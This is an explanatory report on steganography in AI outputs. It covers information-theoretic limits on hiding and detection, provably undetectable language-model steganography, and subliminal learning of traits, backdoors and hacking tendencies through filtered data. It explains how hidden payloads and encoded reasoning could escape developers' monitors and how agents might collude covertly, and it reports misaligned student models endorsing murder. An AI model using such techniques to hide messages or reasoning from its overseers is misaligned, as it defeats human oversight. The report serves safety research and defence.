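# Hidden encoding in AI outputs: how messages and agents could escape their developers' notice

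## What is steganography, and in what ways can an AI's output go unnoticed?

Steganography is the practice of hiding information inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody suspects it is there. The word comes from the Greek for "covered writing", and the practice is ancient. Herodotus tells of Histiaeus, who marked a message on a servant's shaved scalp and sent the man off once his hair had grown back. Today people more often hide information in image files, network traffic or text. AI systems now produce much of the world's text and images, so researchers ask whether their output could hold messages, traits or instructions that developers do not notice, and whether this could happen without anyone intending it.

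### The prisoners' problem

Much of the technical work starts from a story that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, told in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and passes on only what looks innocent to him. They need letters that make complete sense as family news but also contain a hidden message.

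The story illustrates most of the vocabulary. The innocent-looking letter is the cover, and the escape plan hidden in it is the payload. The warden is the observer, which in AI may be a developer, a safety team or a monitoring program. The key is the secret knowledge that lets the receiver read the payload.

Suppose the prisoners have agreed that a sentence with an even number of words stands for 0 and a sentence with an odd number for 1. One of them writes: "The weather has been fine this week. My cough is almost gone now. Please give my regards to Aunt Anna." The sentences have seven, six and seven words, so the letter carries 1, 0, 1. These three binary digits, or bits, can identify one of eight meanings the prisoners chose beforehand. The amount of payload a cover can carry is its capacity, which here is three bits. *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione and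 colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, a document that has either 100 or 101 letters depending on the secret.

A warden who learns the rule can count words too. Cryptographers generally assume that he will learn it, so they make a method's security depend only on the key. In the toy example, the key could be a secret list of which sentences to count. artkpv makes the same point about language models in *artkpv's Shortform*, arguing that a monitor can decode the message itself unless the scheme uses a private key or an undisclosed way of decoding.

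Counting alone proves little, since every letter has sentences of odd and even length. The warden also needs to know what this prisoner's letters look like when they contain no hidden message. That pattern is the reference distribution, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical definitions of steganography depend on having one. The search for hidden information is called steganalysis. A warden can also alter messages instead of only inspecting them. In the Second World War, an American censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

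Simmons had a practical case in mind, verifying a nuclear test ban. The host of the communication channel would decrypt every message and check that it held only the agreed contents. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example of how this check could fail. The sender secretly has two encryption keys. They turn the same message into different ciphertexts, but both ciphertexts decrypt to that message under the host's key. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again with each key, and sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived.

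The host's check correctly finds nothing hidden in the message, because the payload lies in the choice between two equally valid ways of sending that message. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because it exists in the open, yet under reasonable conditions finding it is as hard as breaking the cipher.

Hiding a bit in the choice between two encryption keys makes forgery easier. Suppose the sender adds 16 zeroes to a 48-bit message as proof that it is genuine. With one key, a forger who guesses at random has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of producing an acceptable ciphertext. With two keys, twice as many ciphertexts are acceptable, so the chance rises to 1 in 32,768, which means the hidden bit reduces protection against forgery by one bit.

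### Encryption, watermarks and covert channels

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but the scrambled text stays visible. A prison warden who opens a letter full of gibberish cannot read the plan inside, but he can tell that there probably is one. Steganography hides the existence of the message. A sender can use both methods by encrypting a message before hiding it, so that a warden who finds it still cannot read it.

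A watermark is a mark that a producer puts into its output to show where the output came from. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning*, an essay on LessWrong, says that a watermark may be invisible but is not steganography, because the observer already knows it is there. By that test, a watermark whose existence a company kept entirely secret would count as steganography. A watermark also describes the output that carries it ("a language model wrote this"), whereas a steganographic payload can be about anything. It usually carries a single bit, marked or unmarked, and its designers give up capacity so that the mark survives editing. A fingerprint is a watermark that differs from copy to copy, which lets an owner trace a particular one.

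Covert channels use parts of a system that nobody meant for communication. The computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code. Not everyone separates covert channels from steganography. Simmons described the subliminal channel as a covert channel, and Wendzel and colleagues include the timing of network packets and the state of a mechanical part among the places where steganography can put data, so the fan would count as steganography under their scheme. The distinction is still useful for AI, because even careful reading of a system's text can't reveal a signal that doesn't pass through the text.

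### How AI systems produce text, and who reads it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. After "The weather has been", the word "fine" might have a probability of 30 percent, "cold" 20 percent and "awful" 5 percent, and any of them would read naturally. Someone who uses a payload to steer the draw has the same kind of freedom as Simmons's sender with two keys. People who hid messages used to be held back by the lack of a good statistical description of ordinary covers, but neural networks have supplied one since about 2017, as *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* explains.

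Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training in which a developer adjusts an existing model with chosen examples, perhaps to give it a new skill or tone. Those examples are often another model's outputs. A developer can read or filter them first, but this protects the fine-tuned model only against what a reader or filter can recognize.

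In reinforcement learning, the developer has a person or a program score the model's answers, and the training procedure changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score does not specify how the model should achieve it. If answers with some hidden content happen to score better than answers without it, training will favor the hidden content, whether or not anyone wanted it.

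Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers value it because developers can read it. Schulz (2025), for instance, proposes a two-part argument that a model is safe. The first part is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and the second is that a monitor would detect any that the chain of thought makes possible. Information hidden in the reasoning would undermine the second part. Ordinary users see less than developers do. According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT displays a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI normally keeps the actual reasoning private.

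An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and it may start other agents. Agents write messages, notes, code and files that other agents read, and any of these could carry hidden information. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* recasts the prisoners as agents with a joint task and the warden as an overseer who monitors their conversation. A model can also be both sender and receiver if it hides information in its reasoning and uses it a few steps later.

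### Accidental, incidental and deliberate encoding

The prisoners intend to deceive the warden, but an AI system's output can contain hidden information without anyone intending to deceive. It helps to distinguish the cases by what caused the information to be hidden.

In accidental encoding, an output carries hidden information even though the system was never rewarded for including it. In subliminal learning, for example, one model picks up a trait of another by training on that model's outputs, such as lists of numbers, that seem unrelated to the trait.

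Incidental encoding arises when hiding information helps a model meet another goal that its training rewards. Researchers trained CycleGAN, an image-translation system, to turn aerial photographs into street maps and to rebuild the photographs from the maps. The system learned to hide photographic detail in the maps as a faint pattern, which helped it rebuild the photographs.

In deliberate encoding, as in the prisoners' case, a person or a model sets out to conceal something. For example, a user might ask a model to hide a private message in a restaurant review. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* describes a hypothetical agent that plans a bug fix and, in the same text, reasons about how to insert a backdoor, a secret way into the program.

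These are working definitions, and the distinction between incidental and deliberate encoding is the least secure of them. Saying that a model "sets out" to conceal something implies that it has something like an intention, and the output alone may not show whether it did.

Other writers define the terms differently. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* applies the word "steganography" to hidden information even when the system is not deceptive and does not actively hide anything. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* reserves "LM agent steganography" for an agent that actively avoids detection, and uses "encoded reasoning" for true reasoning that an agent hides inside its chain of thought. Schulz treats encoded reasoning as the wider category, with steganography, linguistic drift and alien reasoning as its three forms.

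This report uses three more terms. Encoded reasoning is working through a problem in a form people cannot read, without disguising it as something else. Steganographic reasoning is working through one problem inside text that appears to be about another. Steganographic messaging is simpler and only requires hiding a given piece of information in innocuous text. A model might well manage one of these and fail at the others, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

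### Four reasons for not noticing

When developers miss something in an AI's output, hiding is only one possible explanation, and probably not the most common.

An AI's output often goes unnoticed because nobody reads it, even when nothing in it is disguised. A company running thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they write, and automated monitors cost money.

Sometimes a person reads the output and misunderstands it. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes an overseer who has to grade a partly completed Sudoku. The AI system has solved the whole puzzle but hands over only some of the digits. The overseer can read every digit and still not know whether they belong to a valid solution, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system. This is because the system did work that the overseer did not do, and the digits do not show that work.

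Other output is visibly unreadable. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how AI companies send an encrypted copy of a model's raw reasoning to the software that uses the model. The software's programmer can see a block of characters that look meaningless, and the documentation explains what it is, so its presence isn't hidden. A chain of thought that drifted into a private shorthand would also belong in this category, as long as a reader could see that it no longer made sense.

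Finally, the output may look entirely ordinary but carry hidden information. Only this last case is steganography. In jessicat's example, an overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot tell them apart from cat pictures with hidden messages. The overseer has to give both the same score, so training on those scores cannot make the system leave the messages out.

The right response depends on why the output went unnoticed. A developer who never opened the log needs to read it, and one who misread the output needs more expertise or a fuller account of how the system produced it. Unreadable text is easy to notice, so a developer can refuse to accept it. None of these measures works against a message hidden in convincing cover text, because a competent person can read that text in full and still approve it.

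### Where the worry about AI began

An early statement of the concern comes from work on confinement, the idea of keeping a powerful AI system in a sealed environment. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to a 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers a system that can only answer questions. One proposed precaution is to allow only three answers: yes, no and undetermined. The paper adds that every further answer gives the system another chance to pass on a secret message, and that a wider choice of answers increases the risk.

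A choice among three answers can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A probability given to three significant figures allows about 900 digit sequences, or close to ten bits, although the questioner may then need fewer follow-up questions. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol that might delay harm from such a system, but he did not present it as a permanent solution.

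jessicat's cat pictures moved the problem from the sealed box to the training process, where the question is what an overseer can reward. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, then raised it for communication between AI systems. They recommend research on making such communication understandable to people, and suggest penalizing messages that people cannot follow or pushing the systems' language toward human language. In discussing side effects, they warn that optimizing too hard for human satisfaction with the messages, as opposed to accurate human understanding, could end in accidental deception. They call steganography "a particular concern" and point to CycleGAN.

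Their warning applies to their own suggestion that machine messages be required to read like human prose. That rule would remove visible gibberish, but a model could still hide a message in its choice among equally natural words.

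## How much information can be hidden, and when is detection impossible?

A sender can hide information only where it has a choice. Suppose a language model gives each of four words a 25 percent probability of coming next in a sentence. The sender can let the four words stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so convey 2 bits with a word that nobody would find odd. If the model gives one word a probability of 100 percent, any other word would look out of place, so the sender can't hide any information there.

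### Entropy as room for hiding

Entropy measures this freedom. For a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The formula gives 2 bits for the four equally likely words and 0 for the certain one. Uneven probabilities lower the entropy even when the number of options stays the same. If one word has a probability of 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

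The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. A reply of 300 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit per token can therefore hide at most 300 bits on average, or about 37 bytes. At one byte per character, that is enough for "Meet at the north gate at ten tonight". A sender could hide more by choosing improbable words, but the text would start to look unusual.

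The room for hidden data varies by medium. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) used a speech generator whose output had an average entropy of 0.35 bits per audio sample. That is less than the text in the example has per token, but at 24,000 samples a second it comes to 8,400 bits a second, so a twentieth of a second of speech has more room than the whole 300-token reply.

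### Cachin's measure of detectability

Entropy sets a ceiling on the payload, but an observer might detect a payload well below it. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the observer's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the output came from the distribution of ordinary covers, P_C, or it came from the distribution of outputs with a payload, P_S. The relative entropy D measures how far apart the two are:

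D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible output x. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin then calls the method perfectly secure. If D is below some small number ε, the method is ε-secure.

D limits how well any observer can do, whatever test the observer uses. Let α be the rate of false alarms, meaning the share of ordinary outputs that the observer wrongly flags, and let β be the rate of misses, the share of payloads that get through. Then

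α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

The left side measures how well the observer's verdicts separate the two kinds of output. The verdicts depend only on the outputs, so they can't separate the two kinds any better than the outputs do. When D is zero, α and β must add up to 1, so the observer does no better than guessing. For example, an observer who catches 30 percent of payloads also flags 30 percent of innocent outputs.

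Suppose a certain word appears in 50 percent of ordinary messages and 60 percent of messages with a payload, and nothing else differs. D is then about 0.029 bits per message. If the observer may never raise a false alarm, the bound simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D), so the miss rate after one message is at least 0.98. D adds across independent messages, so after 100 of them it is about 2.9 bits, and the lower bound on the miss rate falls to 0.13.

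These figures are lower bounds, and a real observer may do much worse. In this example, an observer who tolerates no false alarms can't flag anything, because innocent messages could contain the word any number of times by chance. An observer who accepts some false alarms could flag every batch of 100 messages in which at least 59 contain the word. This would raise a false alarm for about 4 percent of innocent batches and miss about 38 percent of the batches that hide information. With batches of 1,000 and a cutoff of 550, both error rates fall below 1 in 1,000.

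### Observers with limited computing power

An observer in Cachin's model may run any test, however long it takes. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, defines a weaker and more practical requirement through a game in which the observer must guess whether a source is producing ordinary outputs or outputs with a payload. The observer knows everything about the hiding method except the key, can sample freely from the reference distribution, and chooses the payloads. The method is secure if no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than chance.

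This requirement is weaker because an observer with unlimited time could try every key and check whether any of them revealed the chosen payload. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try in practice.

Hopper and his coauthors proved that this kind of security is possible under two conditions, both necessary. The sender must be able to sample from the reference distribution, and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, must exist. Their existence is a widely believed assumption on which much of modern cryptography depends. The proof converts any successful observer into a method for breaking the underlying cryptography, so anyone who trusts the cryptography has reason to believe that no such observer exists.

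The sender in their model doesn't need to know any probabilities, but this makes hiding information slow. A method that has to work for any source must draw about 2ᵇ samples to hide b bits in one block of output, so 10 bits take about a thousand samples and 20 bits about a million.

The probability of the most likely output also limits how much a sender can hide. Suppose that probability is 1 in 1,024, and the sender tries to fit 11 bits into every block. There are 2,048 possible payloads, and the receiver must read each output as only one of them. Averaged over all the payloads, the most likely output can then appear in at most 1 in 2,048 blocks, half as often as it should, and an observer who collects enough samples will notice. Methods that hide a fixed number of bits in every block therefore can't exceed the min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely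 output. The min-entropy is never higher than the ordinary entropy and can be much lower.

### The square-root law

For decades, much work on digital steganography concerned photographs, in which a sender hides data by altering pixels. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so these alterations leave a statistical trace. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) asked how large a payload can be before an observer can reliably detect the trace. Under the square-root law, the safe payload grows only with the square root of the size of the cover.

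In Ker's simplest model, a cover consists of n independent black or white pixels, and the sender uses m of them for the payload. Suppose the payload pixels are white slightly more often than the others. The expected number of white pixels then rises in proportion to m, while the natural variation in that number is proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the excess eventually becomes much larger than the natural variation, and a detector can become arbitrarily accurate.

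If m grows more slowly than √n, Cachin's bound implies that every detector's results approach guesswork as the cover grows. The payload changes the frequency of white at each pixel by an amount proportional to m/n. For small changes, relative entropy grows with the square of the change, so the total over n pixels is proportional to m²/n, which shrinks toward zero as n increases.

Suppose a sender can safely hide 100 bits in 10,000 pixels. With 100 times as many pixels, the sender can safely hide only about 1,000 bits. The safe rate falls from one bit per 100 pixels to one bit per 1,000, so Ker warns against describing a method's capacity as a fixed rate. He also reports that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload. If the key is too short, the observer can exploit the small number of possible sets of altered pixels.

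Independent pixels are a poor model of a photograph. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, though it still assumes that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Ker says that the detectors of the time followed the same pattern in experiments on images. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb and calls the rule a robust guide.

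The square root law does not apply to perfectly secure methods. They leave no statistical traces that add up as the cover gets longer, so their capacity grows in direct proportion to the cover's length.

### What generative models changed

Mathematicians knew before language models existed that perfect security was possible for simple covers. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin built methods for covers whose elements are independent and follow the same distribution, like repeated rolls of a die. In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) extended the result to sources with limited memory and showed that the number of hidden bits per cover can approach the entropy of the source. They also showed that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable.

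Letters and photographs are much more complicated. Filler and his coauthors thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure method of hiding messages in complex covers such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the observer knows the source perfectly.

Generative models avoid this difficulty because they produce the covers themselves. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write, whereas nobody can work out the probability that a person will write a particular email. If sending model-written email is ordinary, the sender has a cover with an exactly known distribution. The observer then has to judge whether the text looks like the model's usual output, not whether it looks human.

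A sender who knows the model's word probabilities can let the payload influence the words without changing how often each one appears. Suppose encryption has turned the payload into bits that look like coin tosses, and the model's next word has a 75 percent chance of being "fine" and a 25 percent chance of being "cold". The table shows one way to use the bits to choose the word.

| | "fine" | "cold" | Total |
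|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Payload bit 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

When the bit is 0, the word is always "fine", and when the bit is 1, "fine" and "cold" are equally likely. The bottom row matches the model's own distribution, so an observer without the key sees "fine" three-quarters of the time, exactly as they would with no payload. The receiver still learns something about the bit, because "cold" can only mean 1 and "fine" makes 0 twice as likely as 1.

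A table like this is a coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) defines a coupling as a joint distribution with given marginals, which are the totals in the last row and column. Many couplings share the same totals. In one of them, the bit and the word are independent, so the word carries no information about the payload.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it corresponds to a coupling between the encrypted payload and the covers. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose totals match the payload and cover distributions, so its outputs follow the cover distribution. Conversely, if a method's outputs follow the cover distribution, the table of joint probabilities for its payloads and outputs has those same totals and is therefore a coupling.

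They also proved that, among perfectly secure methods, those whose coupling has the lowest entropy convey the most information. The information conveyed equals the entropy of the payload plus the entropy of the output, minus the entropy of the two together. The totals fix the first two entropies, so only the third can vary. In the table, the three entropies are 1, 0.81 and 1.5 bits, so the word conveys 0.31 bits, the most that any coupling with these totals can convey.

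To test the theory, they hid random 80-bit payloads in the output of a language model (GPT-2), a speech generator and an image generator. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of earlier methods was many orders of magnitude larger. The most thorough version of their method also used more of the available entropy than earlier methods did, but it took about ten times as long as running the models themselves. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) cites the amount of computation as an obstacle to using the method with a full vocabulary, and notes that the receiver sometimes recovers a wrong bit.

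Newer methods can hide nearly as much information as entropy allows. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) proves that, under suitable settings, its method's average capacity per token approaches the average entropy per token as payloads get longer.

### Zamir's result for language models

In the coupling method, the receiver has to reconstruct the probabilities the sender used, which normally requires the same model and prompt. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) removes this requirement, so the receiver needs only the text and the key.

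Zamir's scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but uses the key and the payload to make the apparently random choices between tokens. He proved that without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting replies from the model's ordinary ones, even if the observer can submit many prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier replies. The scheme therefore meets the computational definition of security used by Hopper and his coauthors. The payload also can't noticeably reduce the quality of the text, since an observer could use any noticeable reduction to tell the replies apart.

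He also proved that the recoverable payload grows in proportion to the length of the reply, provided the text has enough entropy, spread fairly evenly. A model that always gives the same reply to a prompt has no entropy and can't carry a payload undetectably. Very predictable replies are also unsuitable, because they recur so often that an observer could notice changes in their frequency.

In Zamir's demonstration, the language model Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam. A passage of about 150 words hid the user's initials, "OZ", in 10 bits. The passage probably had far more entropy than that, and Zamir did not tune the scheme for capacity. Still, 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 users, enough to identify the author of a supposedly anonymous email in a small organization. Zamir points out that a model running offline could use the same technique to leak internal information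 to people who later read its replies.

### What undetectability depends on

Schroeder de Witt and his coauthors suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value within Cachin's model. The proofs rule out a reliable statistical test only under conditions that a real sender may not be able to meet.

The sender and receiver need a shared key. In the coupling table, encryption with the key made the payload look like coin tosses. Without encryption, the bits of an ordinary message would have patterns. If 60 percent of them were 1, "fine" would appear 70 percent of the time instead of 75, and D would no longer be zero. Schroeder de Witt and his coauthors assume that the sender and receiver exchanged the key earlier over a secure channel. Two AI agents that a developer starts separately would have to get a shared key from somewhere, perhaps their training or an earlier exchange that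 the developer could have logged.

Perfect security also requires the sender to match the distribution that the observer expects. If the observer expects a person's own writing, perfectly imitating a language model doesn't protect the sender. Schroeder de Witt and his coauthors acknowledge that the distribution of normal messages may also shift over time. Hopper and his coauthors caution that their proofs hold only if the sender can sample perfectly from the source, which a human sender may be unable to do. Any mismatch makes security imperfect, and evidence can then build up across messages.

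The same uncertainty can hinder the observer. Anwar and colleagues argue that constructing a reference distribution for a language model's reasoning is circular, because it requires already knowing which samples contain nothing hidden. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods. A crude method might therefore go undetected because the observer has no reliable standard of comparison.

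Control over the random draw also matters. A person who runs a language model on their own computer can change the program that draws the tokens, but the model itself normally supplies only the probabilities. To hide a payload, the model would have to alter those probabilities precisely enough that the changes averaged out over many payloads. The theorems show that this is mathematically possible, but they give no reason to think a model could learn to do it.

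The text also has to arrive unaltered. According to Hopper and his coauthors, wartime censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random for this reason. Zamir expects that a complete rephrasing would remove his payload, so rewriting is an obvious defense. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that senders without a secret key are especially vulnerable, because the number of errors needed to disrupt their communication grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A cover 100 times as long may therefore need only about 10 times as many errors, so spreading a message over more text can make it more fragile.

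A receiver can fail to recover the payload even when the text arrives unaltered. The sender's model might write "sunflower" as two tokens, "sun" and "flower", while the receiver's software reads the same letters as one token and so works from the wrong probabilities. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) presents a way to remove such failures, and warns that this makes covert misuse over text channels more practical. Other methods survive some editing but hide less data. *STEAD* (2026) tests a scheme against inserted, deleted and substituted tokens. It reports capacity in bits per thousand tokens but entropy in bits per token.

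Finally, the proofs assume that the observer sees only the output. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* gives the example of an observer who finds a steganography app on the sender's phone. A developer can often also see the program that draws the tokens and the random numbers it used. If someone had altered that program to tie the numbers to a payload, the text could pass every statistical test, but the developer could still find the altered program on their own server. The receiver's behavior may also reveal the payload, since a message is of little use unless someone acts on it.

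## Can an output carry information that nothing rewarded?

Subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to that trait, is the best-studied case of accidental encoding. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data".

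### The owl experiment

The experiment uses distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the main version, both are copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers give the teacher a trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love owls", then ask it to continue lists of numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and continues with 654, 823, 571 and 298.

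A filter then discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and then asked it to name its favorite animal, phrasing the question in many different ways.

The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favorite, gave the same answer 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference. The method also worked with favorite trees and with computer code instead of numbers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports the same result for written reasoning.

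Nothing rewarded the teacher for putting owls into its numbers. It was not in training when it wrote them, and nobody scored the lists.

Others have since found the effect in several openly available models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers five models, with teachers that wrote random tokens, chemical symbols, math solutions or code. As students came to prefer the teacher's favorite, they also tended to like similar things more. For example, a student whose teacher favored one animal also came to prefer other animals from the same group.

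### Harmful traits and new skills

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which gave harmful answers. Scientific American reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still became more likely to give harmful answers. One student advised a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him in his sleep. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the students answered this way.

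A love of owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and filtered out anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27 to 44 percent accuracy at counting letters. A control student, trained on an ordinary copy's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 27 percent. When the researchers changed which parts of the models they trained, the student's accuracy rose to 60 percent.

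They also transferred a backdoor, which in a language model is a behavior that appears only after a certain trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the tokens it wrote. A student that saw only the written tokens needed 50 times as much data and reached 17 percent at best.

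In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its students, again trained on numbers, tried to hack in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model and at most 7 percent for the controls. Inherited tendencies like this are one way an agent could end up acting against its developers' wishes without anyone planning it. But all the students performed worse than their teachers. Dubiński and colleagues also do not establish how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

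### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and one small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated inputs, that step can't move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer.

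A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. The numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, while its preference for owls depends on *a* alone. The teacher and student both start with each weight at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, so its sum is also 1. The student is then trained on the teacher's numbers, which depend only on that sum. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, and here the two weights have equal influence, so the first step might raise both to 0.1. The student now has a slight preference for owls, although its data contained nothing about them. If training continues until the sums match, both of the student's weights will be 0.5, and it will have half the teacher's preference for owls.

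The same reasoning works for billions of weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the teacher's change in weights as Δ and use a matrix J to record how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, and the student's first step is proportional to

JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step and Δ shows whether the step moves the student toward the teacher. It equals the squared length of JΔ, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs the student imitates. Because Δ came from a step that strengthened the trait, a small step in a similar direction strengthens it in the student too.

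The cleanest demonstration uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, gave the network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognize digits. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, a student in this kind of experiment never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. The student still recognized 55 percent of digits on average, when guessing would give about 10 percent.

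### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora took measurements throughout 100 training runs. On 78 percent of steps, the change that improved the student's imitation also pointed toward better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But when they removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student learned to imitate the extra outputs just as well. In this network, at least, a very weak alignment over many steps accounts for the effect.

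A student that shares its teacher's starting point does not always pick up the teacher's trait. Zhang and Chen found that students learned less from teachers whose weights had moved very far from that starting point. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students imitate the teachers' answers about digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion, while a small network of a simpler type passed on about 41 percent. Even with a shared starting point, a trait may not pass on if the outputs that the student copies barely respond to it.

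The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment either. A system prompt changes what the teacher writes but not its weights, so the teacher and student have identical weights and Δ is zero. The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

### Why filtering by meaning fails

A filter that looks for meaning checks each item for a connection to owls, and no list of numbers has one. But the owl prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes and where, and a student can pick up this pattern from thousands of lists even if each one looks normal. Futurism's *Devil in the Details* quotes Cloud and colleagues' conclusion that filtering might be insufficient "even in principle".

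They had also tried to find the trait by asking language models to judge the data and by giving a model the data as examples in a prompt. Neither method identified it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

A meaningful connection could still exist but be too faint for these tests to detect. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should disrupt meaningful associations and weaken any transfer that depends on them. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They infer that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, though they acknowledge that noise may not be the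 only carrier.

The statistical pattern that carries the transfer differs between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher chose each first number. In Pythia, a family of small research models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another research family. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter more in those models.

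Some data that passes a filter does contain traces of meaning. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a language model that knows the teacher's preference removes any answer that seems to reveal it. A student model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle signs of the preference in those answers, and that people and language models could often identify them. A more sensitive filter might help in such cases, but not with lists of numbers, which contain no such signs.

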